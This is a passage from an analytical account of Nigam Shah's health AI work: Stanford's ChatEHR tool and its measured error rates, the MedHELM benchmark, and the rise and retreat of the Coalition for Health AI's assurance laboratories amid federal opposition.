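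The hospital also has to decide how much of a prediction to show staff. An early project flagged patients who might need advance care planning, a conversation about the treatment they would want if they became seriously ill. Shah told Becker's Hospital Review that his team kept the threshold for a flag secret because they didn't want staff to see a patient's probability of dying and base other decisions on it.

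This sort of review takes staff and money. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, said in a September 2026 interview that monitoring AI is "expensive and tricky" and that it was hard to imagine every hospital doing it unless regulators required it (Duff-Brown, *SHP Launches Podcast on Questions Reshaping Health Policy*, 2026).

### ChatEHR

In January 2024 Stanford launched SecureGPT, a web application that lets staff use language models with patient data inside the hospital's secure systems. Its main drawback was that staff had to copy and paste from the health record. ChatEHR removes that step by putting a chat window in the record. According to VentureBeat, the idea for ChatEHR came from a medical student's question. Testing began with 15 users in January 2025, and on 9 September the hospital opened the tool to about 7,000 physicians and advanced practice providers,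 such as nurse practitioners.

The user opens a tab and chooses the types and dates of data to include. ChatEHR collects the record in FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data. An earlier version used a reporting database that was updated only nightly, which was too slow for clinical decisions, as Stanford HAI's *How To Build a Safe, Secure Medical AI Platform* (2025) explains. The program then picks a language model according to the length of the record. The largest records run to 20 million tokens (words or word fragments), more than a model can take in at once, so ChatEHR splits them, sends the pieces to the model in parallel and combines the answers. Standing instructions tell the model to use only facts from this patient's record and to say when the answer isn't there.

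Most answers arrive in under 20 seconds, but those about large records can take 50. Stanford HAI reports "sub-second response times", which can only be true of part of the process.

The same platform runs seven automations, including the hospice screen. Each applies fixed instructions to whole batches of records. Two early pilots suggest that success depends heavily on the task. Two-thirds of the summaries the program wrote before ear, nose and throat clinic visits were usable, but only one in eight of the shift summaries it drafted for nurses was usable.

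Shah Lab's *ChatEHR* lists more than 3,400 active users and 150,000 sessions as of July 2026, or about 500 sessions a day if the count starts at the September rollout. Use has grown a good deal since the first three months, when about 100 people used the chat window on a given day and there were 23,000 sessions in total. The summary of a 2026 episode of the HLTH Forward Podcast says roughly 3,000 physicians use ChatEHR each day, which Stanford's figures don't support. The podcast's figure is probably close to the total number of users, not all of whom are physicians.

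The team checked the accuracy of summaries, the most common request, on a sample from September to December 2025. A program cut each summary into short passages and found the most similar passages in the patient's record. The team then used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge whether the record supported the summary. Shah and colleagues counted both hallucinations, which have no basis in the record (such as a procedure that nobody documented), and inaccuracies, which contradict it (such as a lab value of 5.0 where the record has 3.5).

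The 719 summaries averaged 0.73 hallucinations and 1.60 inaccuracies each, and half contained at most one error of either kind. Common mistakes in the pilot included putting events in the wrong order, mixing up numbers and attributing actions to the wrong person. If the sample is representative, ChatEHR produced about 7,000 summaries in those 12 weeks, with more than 16,000 unsupported statements. The check can't catch omissions because it examines only what the summary contains. A missing allergy could matter more than a wrong date. The judging model can also be wrong.

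Stanford requires users to watch a training video that tells them to verify answers before relying on them. Shah and colleagues worry that people will check less as they get used to the tool. They plan to link each statement to its place in the record, which should make checking easier. Checking a summary against years of notes takes much of the time the summary was supposed to save.

How much time it does save is uncertain. Pfeffer said in 2025 that emergency physicians in the pilot spent 40% less time reviewing charts at handoffs, according to VentureBeat. For the chat window as a whole, Shah and colleagues assumed a saving of ten minutes per question. With 100 users asking three questions a day, and physician time at $120 an hour, this gives

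$$100 \times 3 \times \tfrac{10}{60} \times \$120 \times 365 \approx \$2.2 \text{ million a year}$$

The language models cost about $20,000 a year, or 16 cents a question, not counting the staff time needed to build the system. If the real saving is two minutes, the benefit falls to about $440,000. The paper's headline figure of $6 million in first-year savings for ChatEHR also needs some care, because the benefits the paper describes include new revenue as well as savings.

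Some benefits are hard to price. In one case, pathologists had run almost 70 stains on a lymph node biopsy without identifying the cancer. ChatEHR found an earlier diagnosis from outside Stanford, which led to a definite answer. The case is a good example of what the tool could do, but it is a single success chosen by the team and doesn't show how often this happens.

### MedHELM

Language models score about 99% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of medical licensing exams, but those questions don't test whether a model can write a discharge summary or assign a billing code. Shah's group built MedHELM to test a wider range of work. Bedi, Cui and colleagues released the first version, *MedHELM*, in 2025. The journal version, *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, followed in January 2026.

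The team first drew up a list of what people in health care do. After 29 clinicians had reviewed it, the list had 121 tasks in five categories. The team then assembled 37 benchmarks, of which 13 were new and 12 of those used health records. It keeps 14 datasets private, partly to protect patients and partly so that developers can't train models on the answers. These are the scores of the nine models in the journal version, on a scale from 0 to 1:

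| Category | Benchmarks | Typical range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | 8 | 0.76–0.89 |
| Clinical note generation | 6 | 0.74–0.85 |
| Clinical decision support | 12 | 0.63–0.77 |
| Medical research assistance | 6 | 0.65–0.75 |
| Administration and workflow | 5 | 0.53–0.63 |

DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini ranked highest on MedHELM, each winning 66% of its head-to-head comparisons with the other models. Rankings on general tests were a poor predictor of MedHELM rankings. GPT-4o, for instance, was in the 80th percentile on general tests but the 56th on MedHELM.

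The models' weak results in administration cast some doubt on the common view that hospitals should start using AI there. In 2022 Shah told Becker's Hospital Review that hospitals should already be using AI for scheduling, intake and billing. Those tasks carry less risk to patients, but the models were poor at assigning billing codes. However, scores from different benchmarks are only roughly comparable, and five benchmarks are few for all of hospital administration.

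Three language models act as a jury for free-text answers, rating each one for accuracy, completeness and clarity. The team compared the jury's ratings with clinicians' ratings on 56 answers, using a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. The jury's agreement with the clinicians was 0.47, about the same as the clinicians' agreement with each other, which was 0.43. Neither agreement was strong. BERTScore, an automatic measure that compares an answer with a reference text, reached 0.44, so the jury's advantage over it was small.

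Even with 121 tasks, MedHELM also leaves out part of daily practice. When Shah and colleagues sorted the questions that staff asked ChatEHR, they found that MedHELM included only ten of the 20 most common tasks. They had used early MedHELM results to choose models for ChatEHR, but concluded that they could not use benchmarks to monitor a tool that people use for anything they like. The later *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) focuses on finding information in the record, which is close to what many ChatEHR users want.

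The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones have overtaken all of them. The ranking is therefore of historical interest, and the low scores don't show what models could do in December 2026. The task list and the private datasets should stay useful longer, because the team can run new models on them and post the results to a public leaderboard.

### Saving time and treating patients

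In his best-known argument about hospital AI, Shah distinguishes efficiency from productivity. He made it in an episode of NEJM AI Grand Rounds dated May 2024. The hosts probably recorded the episode around the end of 2023, since one of them calls ChatGPT a year old.

Shah's example came from a Stanford pilot in which GPT-4 drafted replies to patients' messages and staff reviewed them. His team supported the pilot but did not run it. He gave no figures because the results were under review, but said the workload had not changed much. He said staff felt happier and better supported, and found the task less mentally tiring.

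He then asked what would follow if such a tool worked perfectly. In his example, a doctor gets 200 messages a day and answers them between nine and ten at night. The AI takes over all the replies, freeing that hour for the doctor. Patients receive the same replies as before, and nobody new gets care. Because the hospital now also pays for the tool, its productivity, in his terms, has fallen. He granted that there is some value in making the doctor happier and less likely to burn out or leave.

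One host objected that pushing for productivity could make doctors miserable, because they would just do more of the same work. Shah agreed that this could happen if hospitals measured productivity in relative value units, the US measure of how much billable work a doctor does, and said AI could then "destroy morale in six months". He preferred to count how many primary care needs a health system meets per dollar, and asked why a visit that costs $150 or more couldn't cost $5.

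The host replied that a $5 visit could not pay for a doctor, so primary care physicians would disappear. Shah thought their work would change instead, and pointed out that the number of bank tellers rose after cash machines arrived. This seems the weaker part of his case, because the banking precedent doesn't show who would pay primary care doctors once the visits that fund them cost $5.

ChatEHR has since provided some evidence for the basic distinction. One automation finds patients who could move to a lower-acuity unit. It saves case managers from reviewing about 120 charts a day, which would take roughly four hours, but Shah and colleagues write that those hours do not turn directly into more work done. The gain comes from freeing beds for sicker patients. About 1,700 transfers a year bring in at least $2.4 million in revenue, while the labour saved is worth about $100,000. By the same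 logic, the $2.2 million estimate for the chat window is doubtful, since it converts saved minutes into dollars without showing that anyone used them to treat more patients, though the paper does class time savings as "soft".

### Payment rules and closed models

Shah said no company was offering the $5 visit because companies have to pursue existing budgets, and no health system has a budget for one. He predicted that finance officers would drive medical AI unless clinicians took a more active role. According to the HLTH Forward Podcast, by 2026 he was saying that most AI in American health care was used for billing and prior authorisation, which means getting an insurer's approval before treatment.

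Mello's account in September 2026 partly supports him. She told Duff-Brown's podcast colleague Paul Costello that better-resourced organisations widely used AI for administrative tasks, including billing and insurance approvals, and AI scribes that write up a doctor's conversation with a patient. Tools that predict risk or help with clinical decisions were less common. But scribes mainly save doctors' time, and payment is not the only reason that clinical tools lag. Shah had said on NEJM AI Grand Rounds that the legal system and hospitals' tolerance for risk make it much easier to automate billing than diagnosis.

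In the same interview, he said people should be highly concerned that a couple of technology companies dominated AI. He compared health care's growing dependence on closed models, whose owners keep the workings and training data private, to handing control of the national electricity grid to outsiders. He proposed instead that ten health systems and five medical publishers together train a model on textbooks and carefully chosen patient records, then release it to the public. He said insurers could help pay, since they end up bearing the cost anyway.

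The hosts liked the idea but doubted it would happen. One asked why hospitals that had never pooled their data would start now, and Shah answered that each would get a useful model in return. The other pointed out that health records exist largely for billing and can be a poor guide to how ill a patient is, which is why Shah wanted to select the records. Pressed on how to start the effort nationally, Shah said it would probably take an external shock, as Sputnik had been for the US space programme.

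ChatEHR takes a more modest approach to the problem. Stanford owns the platform and can switch between models. SecureGPT offers 18, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek. This keeps the hospital from depending on any one supplier, but it still relies on models that other companies build. Each question costs 16 cents, which also makes the cost argument for a shared medical model weaker than it was in 2023.

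Shah also argued on technical grounds that hospitals should not expect general models to summarise patient records well, because the models had never seen one and nobody had taught them what a good summary looks like. When a host noted that nobody outside OpenAI knew what GPT-4 had been trained on, Shah conceded the point. His worry was reasonable, given ChatEHR's error counts, but thousands of staff now use general models to summarise records. Models trained on patient records have developed more slowly. In January 2026 Shah and his co-authors judged them to be roughly at the stage ChatGPT's technology had reached between GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Healthcare hasn’t reached its ‘MedGPT moment’*.

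## Co-founding the Coalition for Health AI, 2021–2026

Shah also co-founded the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which aimed to get AI tools tested for the whole country, including hospitals that can't afford reviews like Stanford's. The founders described the problem in 2022 in *Health-related artificial intelligence needs rigorous evaluation and guardrails*, an opinion article for the news outlet STAT. They wrote that algorithms can combine more data than a person can take in, but that patients won't get the full benefit until researchers build more confidence that the tools are accurate, fair and useful. This would require guardrails and a commitment from developers to use them. CHAI relied on that commitment for much of its effect because it had no power to make anyone comply.

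### Founders, board and money

Accounts differ on when CHAI began. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*, Brian Anderson helped found it in 2021, while he was chief digital health physician at MITRE, a nonprofit that advises government agencies on technology. Health IT Analytics' *Coalition for Health AI Releases Blueprint for Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* dates the launch to March 2022. Shah and his co-authors later gave the date as December 2022, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Calls for Development of Assurance*. The founders probably began work in 2021 and announced the coalition the next spring, but this doesn't explain the December date.

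Slides from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) list Stanford Medicine among the founding members, with Mayo Clinic, Duke Health, Johns Hopkins, MITRE and parts of the University of California. CHAI published its first guidance, the *Blueprint for Trustworthy AI Implementation Guidance and Assurance for Healthcare*, in April 2023. By then, leaders from more than 150 organisations had joined. Several federal agencies took part as observers.

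CHAI relaunched as a nonprofit in March 2024. The Coalition for Health AI (2024) named Anderson its first chief executive and John Halamka, president of Mayo Clinic Platform, its chair. In the same announcement, it described Shah, Suchi Saria of Johns Hopkins and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft each as "co-founder and board member". Two federal officials joined the board as nonvoting members: Troy Tazbaz, who ran the digital health centre at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and Micky Tripathi, the national coordinator for health information technology.

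It is unclear whether Shah is still a director of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI). An undated Stanford profile says he is. The Shah Lab biography, which he last edited in December 2025, says that he co-founded CHAI but doesn't mention a board seat, and CHAI's *Who we are* page names no directors.

Fierce Healthcare obtained an agreement in which CHAI's founding health systems, including Stanford, Duke, Mayo and Johns Hopkins, pledged $1.25 million, though it doesn't specify whether that was the total or the amount from each. Some startups share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee, but neither side has disclosed the terms.

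### The plan for assurance laboratories

Shah's main written contribution was the proposal that became CHAI's best-known project. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* called for independent centres to test health AI products. Shah was first author, and his eight co-authors included Halamka, Tazbaz and Tripathi. The medical journal JAMA published the article online in December 2023 and in print the following month.

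They argued that the field already had plenty of guidance. Researchers had published more than 200 recommendations on how to report a model's performance or describe its data. But studies used different criteria, which made models hard to compare, and the country had no public system for applying the guidance. Many tools, such as those for billing, scheduling and early detection of disease, also fell outside FDA regulation. They wanted these tools to meet similar standards.

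The article left many practical details open, and CHAI later filled in some of them. Under the plan in CHAI's *Building Trust in Health AI*, the laboratories' users would include companies that wanted to prove their product worked, hospitals and insurers considering buying one, and health systems that had built their own. Small hospitals without experts could rely on a laboratory's findings.

The laboratory would run the model on records of past patients. CHAI envisioned each laboratory holding data from its own part of the country, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI members hash out remaining questions about AI assurance labs*. A hospital with mostly urban Black patients, for example, could choose a laboratory with records of similar patients.

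Besides measuring accuracy, a laboratory could check for bias, compare results across groups of patients and study how well staff worked with the tool. It could also simulate what would happen if a hospital acted on the model's output under its actual rules and staffing. This simulation is similar to Shah's FURM assessment at Stanford, which also considers whether anyone has time to act on a prediction.

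The results would go into a national registry and on a public report card, which the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) compared to a nutrition label. The laboratory could keep monitoring the tool after a hospital began using it, but CHAI planned to certify laboratories for testing before deployment first.

Who would pay for testing was still undecided in October 2024, when about 80 people from member organisations discussed it in Las Vegas. They agreed that a developer should pay for a test before FDA review. Some thought a hospital should pay for a test it wanted before buying a product, since it already paid to try out new products. A developer that paid might expect a stamp of approval, and would probably add the cost to its price anyway. One doctor suggested splitting the cost.

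Scale was also a problem. One participant compared the variety of health AI models to the differences between a microwave, a boat and an airplane. A laboratory that specialised in one kind of model might not find enough customers, while one that tested every kind might not understand any of them well. It was still unclear who the customers would be, although CHAI had said it would announce its first two laboratories by the end of that year.

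### Startups and conflicts of interest

Startups and their investors objected almost as soon as CHAI announced the plan. Reader (2024) reported in Politico that Julie Yoo, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, worried that universities and hospitals with their own AI incubators could end up reviewing competing products. Punit Soni, chief executive of the medical software company Suki AI, warned that large companies could shape the rules in their own favor and hold back innovation.

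Anderson replied that startups should join if they wanted a say in the standards, and that CHAI would be "a failure" if only universities and big technology companies led it. Halamka promised membership dues on a sliding scale. CHAI later said that laboratories would have to meet ISO 17025, an international standard for testing laboratories, and that this would help keep them free of commercial conflicts.

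CHAI has nearly 3,000 member organisations, according to its website. Of these, 75% are in industry, and about a quarter of those are startups, so startups make up roughly a fifth of the membership. But having a say in the standards doesn't stop a rival from testing a startup's product, which was Yoo's point. Halamka expected major universities to host the laboratories, and in Halamka and Cerrato (2024), *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?*, he called laboratories run by large AI developers "not an ideal situation for ethical reasons". Stanford, Duke and Mayo were among the most prolific developers of health algorithms, according to a source who spoke to Fierce Healthcare. Shah also had a direct interest, because he was in charge of Stanford's AI reviews and had founded health data companies.

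### A private regulator

The FDA's commissioner, Robert Califf, supported CHAI's efforts because his agency didn't have enough staff to police AI. But in June 2024 a group of Republican members of Congress wrote to the agency to caution against "outsourcing" its role to organisations that gave small businesses no place in their governance. Tazbaz and Tripathi left the board the next month. The FDA said it no longer needed to be involved at that level, and Tripathi cited his new job as the health department's chief AI officer.

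Four House Republicans, Dan Crenshaw, Brett Guthrie, Jay Obernolte and Mariannette Miller-Meeks, then wrote to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), as Becker's Hospital Review's *Proposal for AI regulation in healthcare draws Republican criticism* reported that December. They argued that the laboratories could create conflicts of interest and damage public trust. According to Healthcare IT News' *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*, they also questioned whether the HHS technology office had the legal authority to create laboratories that would supplement FDA review.

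CHAI replied that it builds trust through transparency and is neither a regulator nor a gatekeeper, and Anderson has repeated this since. CHAI could not force anyone to submit a product, but the critics had some grounds for suspicion. Two serving officials had co-written the proposal, which suggested that the laboratories could support federal regulation. In September 2024 the deputy secretary of HHS announced that the government would launch a national network. Anderson said at the time that he didn't know what the announcement meant.

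### What a central test can't show

Shamim Nemati, a professor of medicine at the University of California, San Diego, told Reader that AI needed testing in many settings and tuning at each hospital that used it. He preferred conventional trials at several sites under government regulation.

Some simple arithmetic shows why the setting matters. Suppose a model catches a share $s$ of the patients who have a disease and wrongly flags a share $f$ of those who don't. If a share $d$ of all patients have the disease, then the proportion of flags that are right is

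$$\frac{s\,d}{s\,d + f\,(1-d)}$$

A hypothetical model flags 80% of patients who have a disease ($s = 0.8$) and 10% of those who don't ($f = 0.1$). In a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease, 47% of the model's flags are correct, compared with only 14% in a hospital where 2% have it. In practice, $s$ and $f$ also vary between hospitals, because doctors order different tests and record them differently. *A Structured Comparison of the Coalition for Health AI Responsible AI Guide* cites analyses suggesting that FDA-cleared AI can perform significantly worse outside the setting where its developers built it.

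In *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025), McCradden, London and colleagues also saw a major gap in local evidence. They focused on the silent trial, in which a hospital runs a tool on its current patients without letting the results affect care. This can catch problems that testing on old records from another region would miss.

Anderson replied to Nemati mainly that tests on past records would be cheaper than trials at several sites, and added that CHAI would give members toolkits to adapt and monitor their models. CHAI also said that its laboratories would "complement local validation". Shah's statement in the March 2024 announcement was closer to the critics' view. He said that CHAI had to "look beyond just the AI models" and study the workflows around them, the patients and the social setting. A regional laboratory could simulate some of this, but it would still need each hospital's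 details. The objection seems to me to identify a real limit on what the laboratories could prove, though a central test could still have screened out bad products before every hospital spent money on them.

### What CHAI built and dropped

In March 2024 Anderson expected about 30 laboratories to open that year. The following month Massachusetts awarded $550,000 towards one at UMass Chan Medical School, which would run it with MITRE, according to Healthcare Innovation's *UMass Chan Medical School to Establish AI Assurance Lab* (2024). CHAI certified its first service in May 2025. The service ran on software from BeeKeeperAI and let developers test heart failure models on patient data from the medical schools of Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* noted that the service could not show how a model would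 perform on a hospital's own patients.

By then CHAI had mostly dropped the laboratory idea, which Anderson later told Fierce Healthcare had collapsed around the start of Donald Trump's second term, in early 2025. He recalled a conversation with one of the country's best-resourced hospitals, which was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models and couldn't afford to add many more. CHAI decided to help hospitals manage the AI they already had. It announced nothing until June, when Anderson told members at Stanford that "the assurance labs are not dead". He has since called the idea a misstep.

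CHAI endorsed companies such as Signal1 and Ferrum in place of the laboratories. These companies sell hospitals software for tracking their AI tools. In February 2026 CHAI told them to stop calling themselves certified, and it now runs a broader Partner Program. Hospitals still get the monitoring that Shah and his co-authors wanted, but from suppliers that work for them instead of independent testers who publish their results.

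Anderson's explanation is that doctors and nurses cared more about monitoring tools in use than about testing them before purchase. The unanswered questions in Las Vegas support him, but the network must also have become harder to sell after the change of government, because Biden's officials had promoted it. CHAI had also been too ambitious. The JAMA article suggested starting with a few laboratories and trying different approaches, whereas CHAI aimed for 30 in a year. The American Heart Association and the company Dandelion Health are now developing a version limited to models that predict cardiovascular and related diseases.

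### The Joint Commission and the break with Washington

CHAI found a more practical way to reach hospitals through the Joint Commission, the main US hospital accreditor, which already had relationships with the hospitals it inspects. CHAI's laboratories would have had to build those relationships. The two organisations formed a partnership in 2025 to issue guidance on AI, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Tensions rise over health AI oversight and regulation*. But the scheme is voluntary, and Duff-Brown warns in a summary of Michelle Mello's September 2026 interview with Stanford colleagues that "voluntary means uneven". Mello said that hospitals should not be able to run AI tools with very little vetting and no regulatory consequences.

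The federal government turned against CHAI in October 2025. Jim O'Neill, the deputy secretary of HHS, told Politico "They don't speak for us" and called the group a potential cartel that could pressure startups into joining, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition*. He also said nobody should feel compelled to submit their work to competitors for analysis, according to Gizmodo's *Inside the AI Healthcare Coalition That the Trump Admin Hates*. In a newspaper article with the new FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, he ruled out public money for assurance laboratories.

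Anderson said the attack surprised him, because CHAI had met HHS officials several times that year at the government's request. He pointed out that the coalition's members included startups and smaller health care providers, according to KFF Health News' *HHS Declares Coalition For Health AI Won’t Squeeze Out The Startups*. Microsoft and Amazon still left, and Horvitz gave up his board seat. Anderson says no health care provider left. CHAI had already abandoned the national network that O'Neill and Makary were attacking.

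In a report that same month, Shah, Mello, Tina Hernandez-Boussard and others recommended wider FDA oversight and better tools for measuring whether AI works in clinical settings, according to Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight* (2025). Their recommendations would give the government a larger role than CHAI's voluntary programmes do, but are compatible with the 2024 proposal, in which laboratories would have supported regulators.

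### CHAI in 2026

CHAI now mainly brings organisations together and writes guidance. *CHAI Releases 2025 Impact Report Showcasing Key Milestones and Member Community* (2026) reported more than 1,000 active working-group members but only a little over 220 downloads of the groups' publications "in 2026". Even if the year is right and the figure covers only about ten weeks, it is small for a coalition of this size. One executive who had worked closely with CHAI told Fierce Healthcare that it had "thus far failed to deliver". The executive thought the clash with Washington had made CHAI concentrate on its members' needs, but doubted that it would win back the trust of those who had left.

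In July 2026 the coalition launched an initiative to help public health agencies evaluate and use generative AI, according to PYMNTS's *Coalition Launches National Initiative to Test and Scale Health AI* (2026). In August it set up a group to write playbooks on the cybersecurity risks of the most powerful models, as Hughes (2026) reported in *CHAI creates work group to counter frontier AI model cybersecurity risks*.

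Federal regulation has meanwhile stalled, and states are setting up sandboxes, supervised schemes for testing new products. In Hughes (2026), *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*, published on 2 December, Anderson argues that the biggest obstacle for health care AI is a lack of proof that the tools work. The founders raised much the same problem in 2022, and the laboratories were meant to solve it.
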